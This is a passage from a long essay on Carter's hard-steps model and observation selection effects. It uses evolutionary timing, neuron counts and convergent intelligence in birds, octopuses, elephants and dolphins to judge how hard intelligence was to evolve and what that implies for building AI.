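Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, worked out what the survivors of such a process would see. Imagine someone with one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten digits on each. By a rough calculation, only about one attempt in 10,000 opens all five in time. Here are the average times, first with no deadline and then in the rare successful attempts:

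| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

The two easiest locks take about as long as they normally would. The two hardest take the same time as each other, even though one is ten times as hard as the other. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would look no different, because we only hear about the attempts in which it happened to open quickly.

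The result follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a step has a constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time, so that its expected wait is 1/λ. The probability density for a wait of length *t* is

λe<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

If the expected wait is much longer than the whole habitable period *T*, then λ*t* stays close to zero and the density is close to λ, whatever the value of *t*. For *n* hard steps in a row, the joint density of all the waits is therefore about

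λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>*n*</sub>

When *n* steps are each very unlikely to happen within a period *T*, but all of them do, every way of fitting the waits into that period is about equally likely. The steps' rates, λ, determine how many planets succeed but have almost no effect on how long each step takes on the successful ones. Each wait averages about *T*/(*n* + 1), and so does the time left at the end.

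For example, if planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence requires two steps, with expected waits of 100 billion and 100 trillion years, only about 1.5 planets in a million complete both steps in that time. On those planets, each step takes 1.8 billion years on average, even though one is a thousand times as hard as the other.

This is a serious problem for Brooks's method of ranking stages by their length. Among hard steps, differences in duration are almost entirely due to chance. Elapsed time can still help tell a hard step from an easy one, because a hard step is unlikely to happen in a tiny fraction of the time available.

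### How many hard steps there could have been

The chance of completing all *n* steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Among planets that finish by the deadline *T*, the share that has finished by an earlier time *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Shulman and Bostrom use an estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years, out of about 5.5 billion in all. We therefore finished after 4.4 billion years. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is (4.4/5.5)<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, which is the figure Hanson got. Other numbers of steps give these results:

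| Hard steps | Average time left at the end | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 12 | 420 million years | 7% |
| 20 | 260 million years | 1% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 0.00000002% |

Carter at first allowed only one or two hard steps, because the Sun seemed to have half its life left. Later work showed that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable much sooner, which allowed for more steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists later estimates of four steps and of five or six, and an analysis in which any number up to 12 fits the evidence.

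The model does rule out a history with hundreds of hard steps, such as a long series of lucky improvements to the brain. Shulman and Bostrom count this in favour of AI being feasible, since it removes many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. This support is limited, because we can't infer how hard each step was from the number of steps. A single step with an expected wait of 10<sup>100</sup> years would fit the dates as well as one with an expected wait of 20 billion years.

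Some kinds of bad luck also don't show up in the timing of evolutionary steps. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that the first design to appear shuts out all others, and that only one design in a billion can lead to a human mind. Nearly every planet would then reach a dead end, but on the lucky ones, evolution would seem to have gone at a normal pace. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model can't detect this, and suggest that engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though engineers can start again more easily than evolution can.

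Hard steps may not be permanent, since an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that had made one. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such losses would make long gaps between steps less common on successful planets, so the model would undercount the hard steps. They think the error is modest at plausible rates of disaster, because long gaps also give evolution more chances to make the next step.

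### The last six million years

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees so recently, about 6 million years ago, that the model supports a definite conclusion about the period since. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened. The other six then fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, and the chance that at least one of them falls within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since the separation.

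Hanson extends the limit of one step to the last 100 million years. This longer limit is less certain because the same calculation gives a 13 per cent chance of a second step in that period.

It is harder to judge whether the human interval contained even one hard step. Its length of 6 million years doesn't rule one out by itself, because the model predicts that intelligence will follow quickly after the last hard step, when only easy ones remain. The informative period is how long that step took to happen once everything it needed was in place.

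If only one hard step remained, then on planets that succeeded it could have come at any time before the deadline with about equal probability. This gives a simple way to compare different ideas about what the step needed:

| What the last step needed | In place since | Chance of so short a wait if the step was hard |
|---|---|---|
| An apelike mind | 6 million years ago | 0.5% |
| Hands | 100 million years ago | 8% |
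| Whatever the common ancestor of birds and mammals had | 320 million years ago | 23% |
| A simple nervous system | 580 million years ago | 35% |

The first row is evidence against a hard human step. An easy step with an expected wait of 5 million years would happen within 6 million years about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a hard step. Someone who initially thought a hard step was a hundred times as likely as this easy one would end up roughly undecided between them. In the lower rows, the wait is unsurprising, and the dates are only weak evidence against a hard step.

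*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, describes how a hard step could have happened after the chimpanzee split. It divides intelligence into an "easy" part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a "hard" part, which appears only through enormous luck. In this scenario, our ancestors had an early version of the easy part and a crude substitute for the hard part. Then the hard part appeared by chance, and selection quickly reshaped the rest of the mind to use it. This works only if the easy part had already existed for a long time. The most recent piece of it that the essay identifies is the hand, dated to about 100 million years ago, which leaves enough time for the lucky step to be believable. A reader objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds, which suggests that any hard step came earlier.

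Hanson's version emphasizes combinations of features. Brains have grown relative to bodies in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out, so if a capacity for large brains was a hard step, it probably evolved before the two lineages split. The last step may instead have needed several features in one animal, such as a large brain and good hands. But a combination is complete only when its last feature evolves. If the step also needed an upright posture that left the hands free, the wait was a few million years at most, and this case belongs in the first row.

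So the dates alone can't show whether the human step was hard. We would also need evidence from brains and behaviour about how much of the human mind was new.

### Estimating how slow the steps were

Most users of Carter's model assume that the steps were hard and then ask how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each would be expected to take. In their main example, which has four steps, the Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life begins 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appear 1.8 billion years ago and sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago. Human intelligence appears roughly at the present, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years.

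They assumed almost nothing about how long each step should take. The expected wait could be anything from about five minutes, roughly how fast bacteria can divide, to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every factor of ten in between equally likely. They then adjusted these probabilities to fit the dates, taking into account that nobody would be around to record a failure.

The dates ruled out very fast steps, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to have had an expected wait of only 100 million. But they could not rule out very slow steps, because once a step is hard, making it harder does not change what survivors would observe. Including the dates cut from 18 to 0.03 per cent the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence in time. It raised from 29 to about 89 per cent the probability that the chance is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>,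 which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe.

The estimated rarity of intelligence depends heavily on the upper limit of 10<sup>19</sup> years for each expected wait, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. They found that to reverse their conclusion, with even odds that the chance of success is above 10 per cent, the limit for each of the four waits would have to fall to about 4 billion years. That amounts to assuming from the start that no step was hard. They defend a high limit on the grounds that a step may need one exact combination of many parts. As Moravec pointed out, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so extremely long waits are easy to imagine. Language could be such a case if it depended on a particular set of gene variants that were useless separately. If each variant was useful on its own, natural selection could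 have collected them one by one, and the wait would be far shorter.

The study also tells us little about the human interval. Its last step runs from sexual reproduction to language and includes the first animals, the first neurons and every brain since, so a difficulty anywhere in those 1.2 billion years would produce the same result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that only an exceptionally fast step, completed within tens of millions of years, would rule out extremely long expected waits. An interval of 6 million years would be short enough, if the starting point really was an apelike mind.

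In *A Lonely Universe* (2022), the astronomer Charles Lineweaver disputes the assumption that intelligent life elsewhere would have to pass through steps like ours. Complex cells, their form of sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence are peculiar to our branch of life, and hundreds of other lineages on Earth have done without them. Lineweaver compares the calculation to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when it will happen on other planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if much easier routes to intelligence existed, a typical observer should have evolved by one of them, and we don't seem to have.

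The objection matters for AI even if intelligent aliens are as rare as both sides suspect. Suppose the improbable steps were complex cells or sexual reproduction, which an engineer can skip. Intelligence could then be nearly absent from the universe and still be manageable to build.

### Whether the environment caused the delay

Carter knew of no good reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) that there are several geological reasons, above all the lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history. Judging by the highest settlements today, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air reliably reached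 the level humans need only about 400 million years ago.

On this account, humans appeared late in the Earth's history because the planet has been fit for them for only the last 9 per cent of it. Evolution may have taken each step fairly promptly once conditions allowed it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried assuming that animals could not move onto land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were vertebrates on land. This made fast steps much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still lay on rates that give a planet less than one chance in a trillion of evolving intelligence. Much of that probability comes from the generous upper limit on the expected waiting time for each step.

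Mills and colleagues also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were really improbable. The first organisms to make a step may have taken all the available space, preventing others from repeating it. They may also have changed the planet so that the step couldn't happen again, as oxygen-producing microbes did when they destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life began. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without leaving recognisable traces. Mills and colleagues argue that another explanation fits, but they don't claim to have shown that Carter's model is false.

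In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one step might have been waiting for the right conditions. But the gaps between the major steps are roughly similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left, which Hanson thinks would be a remarkable coincidence unless there were several hard steps. He also argues that something must explain why we see no civilisations spreading across space. If no past step was hard, then either some other very unlikely event occurred, perhaps one with only a single chance to go right, or a nearly impassable barrier still lies ahead of us.

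The argument from spacing is weaker than it sounds. In the model, hard steps have equal waits on average, but individual waits vary widely. If five steps fall at random, the longest of the four gaps between them is typically about eight times the shortest. For the five steps that Mills and colleagues examine, the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. These gaps are more even than we would expect from the model, perhaps partly because people have used even spacing to choose the candidate steps. The time the Earth has left is better evidence because nobody chose it, but it is a single number. The sky would be just as empty if the improbable event had been the origin of life, so its emptiness doesn't show that the later steps were improbable.

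Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* reports ways to test the two accounts. Geologists could work out when the Earth became suitable for each step, biologists could look for signs that a step happened more than once, and astronomers could check how many other planets have oxygen-producing life.

Mills and colleagues make a separate argument about the human step. Tool use, problem solving, communication, learning from others and a sense of self all occur in other species, and they find no single ability unique to humans that would account for advanced technology. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction.

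If most of the ingredients are widespread, our ancestors may have had only a small gap left to cross, which makes an easy step more plausible. But widespread ingredients also tend to be old, so clever animals would have had most of them for a very long time, perhaps hundreds of millions of years, without any known species putting them together. That moves the human step down the table, towards the rows where a hard step is believable. Competition from humans can explain why no other species has done it since we appeared, but not why none did it before. Mills and colleagues mention that an earlier species might have gone unnoticed, because traces of an industrial civilisation from the distant past might be impossible to tell from natural ones.

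## Intelligence that evolved more than once

In the 1978 version of his essay, Moravec used octopuses to argue that intelligence is easier to build than people assume. Vertebrates and molluscs both include clever species, although their last common ancestor had only a simple net of nerves. Most molluscs are unimpressive shellfish, but octopuses and squid developed large brains and image-forming eyes independently of vertebrates. Birds gave Moravec another example, since our last common ancestor with them was an early reptile. He compared these cases with flight, because birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

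A single flying species would show that flight is possible. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, which also shows that it didn't depend on one freak accident. Biologists call the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages convergent evolution. Mills and colleagues give the example of image-forming eyes, which have evolved perhaps 40 times. The biologist Ernst Mayr concluded from this that evolving eyes is "not at all improbable".

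The observation selection effect doesn't guarantee that an ability will also appear outside our own lineage, so we can learn from the cases where one does. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation to show how much. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding it on Earth makes the 100 per cent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1 per cent hypothesis.

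The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside the human line. Suppose that 100 other lineages each had the same chance of getting from a worm's nervous system to something like an octopus's. If that chance was one in a million, the probability that at least one succeeded is about one in 10,000. If it was one in a hundred, the probability is 63 per cent. A single success therefore favours one in a hundred over one in a million by more than 6,000 to one, and two successes favour it by about 50 million to one. The number of lineages is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it.

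Most of the more than 30 major groups of animals never produced anything as clever as an octopus, so the chance for each lineage can't have been high either. The calculation also covers only what happened after the lineages separated. Whatever they inherited from a common ancestor counts as a single success, on the line that led to us.

### What the animals can do

The argument depends on how clever these animals are, and Moravec's evidence was mostly anecdotes. One came from a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl several times, retreats to its den, then comes back out, grips the bowl and pulls the cork. Moravec also described elephants that stuffed mud into the bells around their necks so they could steal bananas quietly at night. Stories like these are hard to weigh because people are more likely to remember and film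 an animal's successes than its failures.

#### Crows and their relatives

Researchers have studied corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens, jays and magpies, much more carefully. Shulman and Bostrom cite Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik, who reported this in 2002, had not trained her to do it, so it looked like an invention. Christian Rutz and colleagues later found that wild crows of the same species bend plant stems when they make tools, so Betty may have been using a natural behavior. But rooks don't normally use tools in the wild, and Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery found in 2009 that captive rooks also bent wire into hooks, after some practice with ready-made ones.

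The best-known evidence for planning comes from ravens. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box with a stone, and then took the box away. Later, they offered each bird a tray with the stone and several useless objects, and 15 minutes after that they brought the box back. The ravens picked the stone and used it about four times out of five, and they did at least as well when they had to wait overnight. Critics replied that the training had already taught the birds to associate the stone with food, so they might have chosen it without thinking about the future. Johan Lind then showed that a simple computer model of learning by association, with no ability to imagine the future, could produce much the same results.

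Some findings have failed to replicate. Earlier experiments had suggested that Eurasian jays take account of what a watching bird can see or wants to eat when they hide food. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues, including Nicola Clayton, who had worked on the original experiments, ran five experiments and found little evidence that the jays took account of either. In a 2008 experiment, some magpies with a coloured mark on the throat tried to remove it when they could see their reflection, which suggested that they recognised themselves. Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition.

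In the latest study, published in *Science* in October 2026, crows made accurate visual decisions about twice as fast as primates, including people (The Transmitter, *Crows have brains 'in the fast lane'*, 2026). The birds had to judge which way a field of dots was moving while some of the dots moved at random as a distraction (Bassi, *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed*, 2026). The crows may have been so quick partly because signals have less distance to travel in a small brain. The study is impressive evidence about bird vision, but it tested only two birds, both male (Cockerill, *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test*, 2026), and it has little to do with reasoning.

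#### Octopuses

Octopuses have done less well in laboratory tests than their reputation suggests. In *The Mind of an Octopus*, Godfrey-Smith reports that they can find their way through simple mazes, tell two familiar places apart by sight and unscrew jars, even from the inside, but that they learn these things slowly. In an experiment at the Seattle Aquarium, two keepers wore identical uniforms. One regularly fed eight giant Pacific octopuses, and the other touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks, all eight behaved differently towards the two keepers.

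Other stories have simpler explanations. Octopuses in at least two aquariums learned to put out the lights by squirting water at the bulbs, but an animal that dislikes bright light could do this without understanding electricity. Godfrey-Smith notes that raiding neighbouring tanks is not very different from moving between tide pools.

#### Elephants and dolphins

Experiments with elephants have had mixed results. Preston Foerder and colleagues (2011) hung fruit out of reach of three Asian elephants. After several sessions without success, the youngest, a seven-year-old called Kandula, rolled a large plastic cube under the fruit and stood on it. When the cube was gone, he used other objects as steps. The two older elephants never solved the problem. Moti Nissani had earlier taught elephants to take the lid off a bucket to get at food. He then put the lid on the ground beside the open bucket.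 The elephants kept picking up the lid before they took the food, which suggests that they had learned a routine without understanding what the lid did.

The most convincing work on dolphins tests how well they follow instructions. Louis Herman and colleagues taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one of gestures and one of sounds. The dolphins could obey new sentences in which word order mattered, for example by taking a hoop to a ball rather than the ball to the hoop. Moravec went further and wrote that dolphins can communicate complex ideas to each other. A famous 1960s experiment by Jarvis Bastian shows how easily that impression can arise. He put two dolphins in a divided tank where only the female could see a light, while the male had to choose the correct paddle. The male chose correctly, which suggested that the female was telling him what to do. But she made the same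 sounds when he could see the light himself, and even when he was not there, so he had probably just learned to use noises that she made anyway.

Much of the evidence for insight, planning and understanding other minds is therefore weaker than it first appeared. Critics have raised similar doubts about experiments on apes, so the gap between apes and corvids may be no wider than before. The argument from convergence depends only on flexible learning, good memory and an ability to solve some unfamiliar problems, and crows, octopuses, elephants and dolphins all have these to a far greater extent than worms do.

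### How birds do it with small brains

Moravec thought that animals with near-human intelligence all had about a hundred billion neurons. Brain sizes seemed to support this for elephants and whales, but a raven's brain weighs only around 15 grams. Neuroscientists had no good way to count the neurons in whole brains until the 2000s, when Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed one. They dissolve the tissue until only the cell nuclei remain, stain the ones from neurons, and count a small sample.

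Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used this method in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They found that the brains of parrots and songbirds, the group to which crows belong, contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Corvids and parrots also have an unusually large share of them in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. As a result, the cleverest birds have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports that the team examined 28 species, with counts of up to 2.17 billion neurons in songbirds and 3.14 billion in parrots. (Lewis describes these as forebrain neurons, but they are totals for the whole brain.)

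Moravec's threshold was thus about 50 times too high for ravens, if he was right that they rival the cleverest mammals. The elephant's brain is also a problem for the threshold. It has about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as ours. But 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, so the location of neurons seems to matter as well as their number.

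Reptile brains can help show whether birds and mammals inherited their large numbers of neurons or evolved them separately. Birds are more closely related to lizards and crocodiles than to mammals, so if the common ancestor of birds and mammals had a neuron-rich brain, reptiles would have had to lose it. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) compiled neuron counts for 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body size. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, while a goldcrest, a songbird lighter than a teaspoon of water, has 164 million.

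Kverková and colleagues fitted these numbers to the family tree and found only four major changes in the relationship between brain size and neuron number in more than 300 million years. They happened at the origin of mammals, at the origin of birds, in monkeys and apes, and in a large group of land birds that includes crows, parrots, owls and hawks. Two of the four happened among our ancestors, where selection effects could make an improbable change look ordinary. The other two happened in birds and had a similar result. It is hard to believe that each change needed enormous luck.

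Kverková and colleagues suggest that energy was the main obstacle to evolving neuron-rich brains. Neurons use a lot of energy even when an animal is resting, so a big brain is a disadvantage for a reptile that survives by saving energy. Birds and mammals became warm-blooded separately and had to eat much more anyway, so extra neurons added relatively little to their energy needs. The naked mole-rat fits this explanation, since it is a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its temperature, and its forebrain is nearly as sparse in neurons as a reptile's. However, researchers have found only limited evidence that brain size correlates with metabolic rate among mammals or among birds. If this explanation is right, neuron-rich brains took a long time to evolve partly because animals first needed a better food supply, and engineers can avoid that delay because they can use electricity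 from power stations.

### Whether birds and mammals inherited the same circuits

Two lineages with similar numbers of neurons can still have inherited the important part, the wiring, from a common ancestor. If the common ancestor of crows and apes already had the circuits that support thinking 320 million years ago, the two would count as only one success, and it would be in our own ancestry. Neuroscientists have argued about this for half a century. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the dispute.

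Mammals have a neocortex, a sheet of six layers of neurons that processes information from the senses and sends the results elsewhere. Birds have nothing that looks like it. Much of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists took this to mean that birds act mostly by reflex. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten traced the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the corresponding region in birds, the dorsal ventricular ridge, grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. He concluded that the two had evolved separately.

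Both sides had good evidence, but of different kinds, and neither did much to explain the other's. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches by tracing individual cell types, partly with a technique that shows which genes each cell is using.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) followed the formation of neurons in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were very similar, but they formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the brain. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) mapped the cell types of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and lizards. They also found similar circuits made from different kinds of neuron. In birds, cells from different parts of the embryo can become the same type. This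 makes it harder to identify a region's evolutionary origin from its place in the embryo, which was Puelles's method.

Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found more similarity between birds and mammals in the remaining study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. They compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. These were very similar across species for supporting cells and for inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. They varied more for excitatory neurons, which carry most of the signals between regions. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a 2026 study of vision in birds, likewise summarizes recent work as showing that evolution mostly kept the inhibitory neurons while the excitatory ones diverged.

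The researchers still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches thinks the results support Puelles, Onur Güntürkün thinks they are closer to Karten's view, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led one of the studies, thinks both men were right. Who was right matters less to the argument about difficulty than which parts are old. Birds and mammals seem to have inherited neurons, inhibitory cells and some of the genetic controls from their common ancestor. The two lineages then evolved large, similar circuits from partly different cells, which is good evidence that evolving them didn't require extraordinary luck.

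Birds also show that a neocortex isn't necessary for clever behaviour. *Conscious birds*, a 2025 review, describes layers and columns of fibres in the bird pallium that resemble those of the cortex, but only in sensory areas. Complex behaviour presumably depends on the areas that combine information from several sources, and those areas lack this arrangement.

### The octopus brain

The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived much earlier. It was wormlike and, according to Godfrey-Smith, may have had simple eyes but not much of a brain. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, close to the range for dogs. Its brain forms a ring around the oesophagus and has nothing like a pallium.

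An octopus's arms contain nearly twice as many neurons as its central brain. Each sucker may have 10,000 neurons for touch and taste, and a surgically removed arm can still reach and grasp. To test whether the brain can direct an arm, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) built a transparent maze in which an arm had to leave the water to reach food. The arm's chemical sensors were no help outside the water, so the octopus had to steer it by sight. The animals learned slowly, but nearly all of them succeeded. Their eyes guided the general route, while the arm seemed to feel its own way along.

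Despite these differences, octopuses, like vertebrates, appear to have separate short-term and long-term memories and to learn from reward and punishment. Godfrey-Smith thinks this kind of learning may have evolved several times, though the wormlike ancestor may already have had a simple form of it. Either way, the octopus's large brain and most of what it does evolved after that ancestor. The octopus is therefore the best evidence that the evolution of flexible, problem-solving animals from ones with simple nervous systems didn't depend on a fluke.

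### Whether neurons evolved only once

Octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, so their intelligence is not evidence of how hard neurons were to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom treat the nervous system as having evolved only once. If so, its evolution could have required any amount of luck, and we would have no second case to compare it with.

Neurons may have evolved separately in comb jellies. Comb jellies are not our ancestors, so our existence did not depend on their having neurons. In 2014, Leonid Moroz and colleagues published the genome of a comb jelly called the sea gooseberry. They found no sign that its neurons use serotonin, dopamine or several other chemicals that most animals' neurons use to communicate. The genome also lacked many of the genes that other animals use to build neurons.

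Much of the dispute is about the animal family tree. If comb jellies were the first animal group to branch off, either neurons evolved twice, or they evolved once and sponges, which have none, lost them. Darrin Schultz and colleagues supported this tree in 2023 by comparing which genes sit together on the same chromosome. Sponges share certain rearrangements with other animals, but comb jellies and the single-celled relatives of animals lack them. But in 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King analysed a large set of genes and concluded that sponges branched off first. On that tree, the simplest history is that neurons evolved once, after sponges branched off.

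Other evidence supports a single origin of neurons. Comb jelly neurons produce electrical signals and release chemicals from small packets, as ours do. The cells of the nerve net are fused to one another, but they connect to other types of cell through ordinary synapses, the junctions across which neurons pass signals. Eisuke Hayakawa and colleagues found in 2022 that comb jellies and members of the jellyfish group use similar short chains of amino acids as messengers, and suggested that their neurons have a common origin. But some of this machinery is older than neurons. Single-celled relatives of animals have several of the proteins found in synapses, so two lineages could have separately evolved similar cells from the same inherited parts.

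A separate origin in comb jellies would be good evidence that a simple nerve net was not extremely improbable once animals had those parts. It would be weaker evidence about our own kind of neuron, because comb jellies have not evolved a brain in more than 500 million years. Many planets might still get nerve nets while only a few get neurons that can support a mind.

Even if neurons evolved only once, that would not prove that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues illustrate this with photosynthesis. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of algae and plants took in a bacterium that could live on sunlight, and its descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did the same thing with a different bacterium between 90 and 140 million years ago, although biologists long thought it had happened only once. Only three species of it are known. If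 they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would know that photosynthesis had entered complex cells twice. A small group of animals that evolved neurons independently could also have disappeared without a trace.

### Luck that the lineages share

Even in the best examples of intelligence evolving independently, the lineages may all have inherited something that took luck to evolve. Eyes are the standard example of shared inheritance. The eyes of people, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and a control gene called *PAX6*, which existed before the lineages separated. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure mechanism in our common ancestor with octopuses could have played the same role for intelligence. It might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve and done little at the time, but later made large brains possible.

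Vertebrates and octopuses both reused the protocadherin genes, which help growing neurons recognise one another and connect. Vertebrates have many copies, and the octopus genome, which Caroline Albertin and colleagues published in 2015, has 168. The copies multiplied separately in the two lineages. Intelligence may depend on a few inherited parts like these, or evolution may just have used what was available and would otherwise have used something else. Most descendants of the same wormlike ancestor, including earthworms and clams, never became clever, so the parts were not enough by themselves, but this doesn't tell us whether inheriting them was a stroke of luck that intelligence needed.

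Shulman makes the same point in a set of slides on AI and observer selection. If it is relatively easy to get from a flatworm-like ancestor to an octopus, a crow or an elephant, human-level intelligence may also be relatively easy to evolve from such animals. Alternatively, the step from them to humans may be hard, or the ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. We would find such a design on our planet however rare it is elsewhere.

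Lineages on the same planet also share its physics, geology and history, and the Earth could be an unusually good place for brains to evolve. Mammals, birds and octopuses all depended on oxygen, for example, so we can't infer from their convergence how often planets have enough of it. This kind of luck matters much more for estimating how common aliens are than for building AI. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the absence of meteor impacts corresponds to any serious problem in AI design. They find it somewhat more plausible that the evolution of early neurons involved a hidden difficulty that AI designers would also face.

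### Designs that might not scale up

An animal can behave cleverly because of a design that could never lead to a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which play better than people but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. If the octopus or the crow has such a design, we can learn little about how hard it is to reach the human level from how easily that animal evolved.

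There is some reason to doubt that either octopus or bird brains would work well if they were much larger. Octopuses lack myelin, the fatty insulation that lets thin nerve fibres carry signals quickly. They can speed up signals only with thicker fibres, and a much larger brain of that kind would soon run out of room. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids*, a review, argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of the mammalian cortex, and may therefore need more neurons for the same computation. But neurons in a bird's brain are so densely packed that a large one could hold an enormous number. We can't tell how well such a brain would work, because a crow couldn't fly with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's.

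These problems mostly come from biological tissue, so they have little bearing on an argument about algorithms. An engineer can connect any two parts of a computer without worrying about myelin. The finished circuits of birds and mammals are also similar, and since the mammalian version led to human minds, it would be a little surprising if the bird version were a complete dead end.

Elephants and dolphins have a neocortex like ours, so they give us the least reason to doubt that their intelligence is the same kind of achievement as ours. But our last common ancestors with them lived only about 100 million years ago and already had a mammalian brain, so they are also the most likely to have inherited any lucky accident that made our own intelligence possible. Octopuses share very little inheritance with us that could include such an accident, but their brains are so unlike ours that we can't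 be sure their intelligence is the same kind of achievement. Crows are in between. No single species is good evidence on both counts, so the case is strongest when we take them together.

### The stages that convergence covers

| Stage of evolution | Independent cases outside the human line | Where great luck could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| First cells to first neurons | None that concerns intelligence | Anywhere |
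| First neurons | Comb jellies, if their neurons evolved separately | Anywhere, if neurons evolved once |
| Simple nervous systems to flexible problem solving | Octopuses | In what the wormlike ancestor already had |
| Early reptiles to the cleverest nonhuman animals | Crows and parrots | In what the early reptile already had |
| Early placental mammals to the cleverest nonhuman animals | Elephants and dolphins | In what the early mammal already had |
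| Apelike minds to human-level intelligence | None alive today | Anywhere |

Examples of convergent evolution therefore cover nearly all of the time between the first neurons and the apes, the stage that Brooks considered the hardest. Several lineages completed some version of this stage, although only ours had to for us to exist. This suggests that the stage probably doesn't contain a step that evolution could complete only by extraordinary luck. An engineer might still find vision or movement very laborious to build, since each lineage evolved over hundreds of millions of years and across an immense number of animals.

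The human stage has no such support, since we know of no other species that developed science or advanced technology. Shulman and Bostrom warn against reading too much into this because, like Mills and colleagues, they think humans may have prevented any other species from taking that step. If the first technological species on a planet usually prevents a second, most such species will be the only one on their planet, even where the step is easy.

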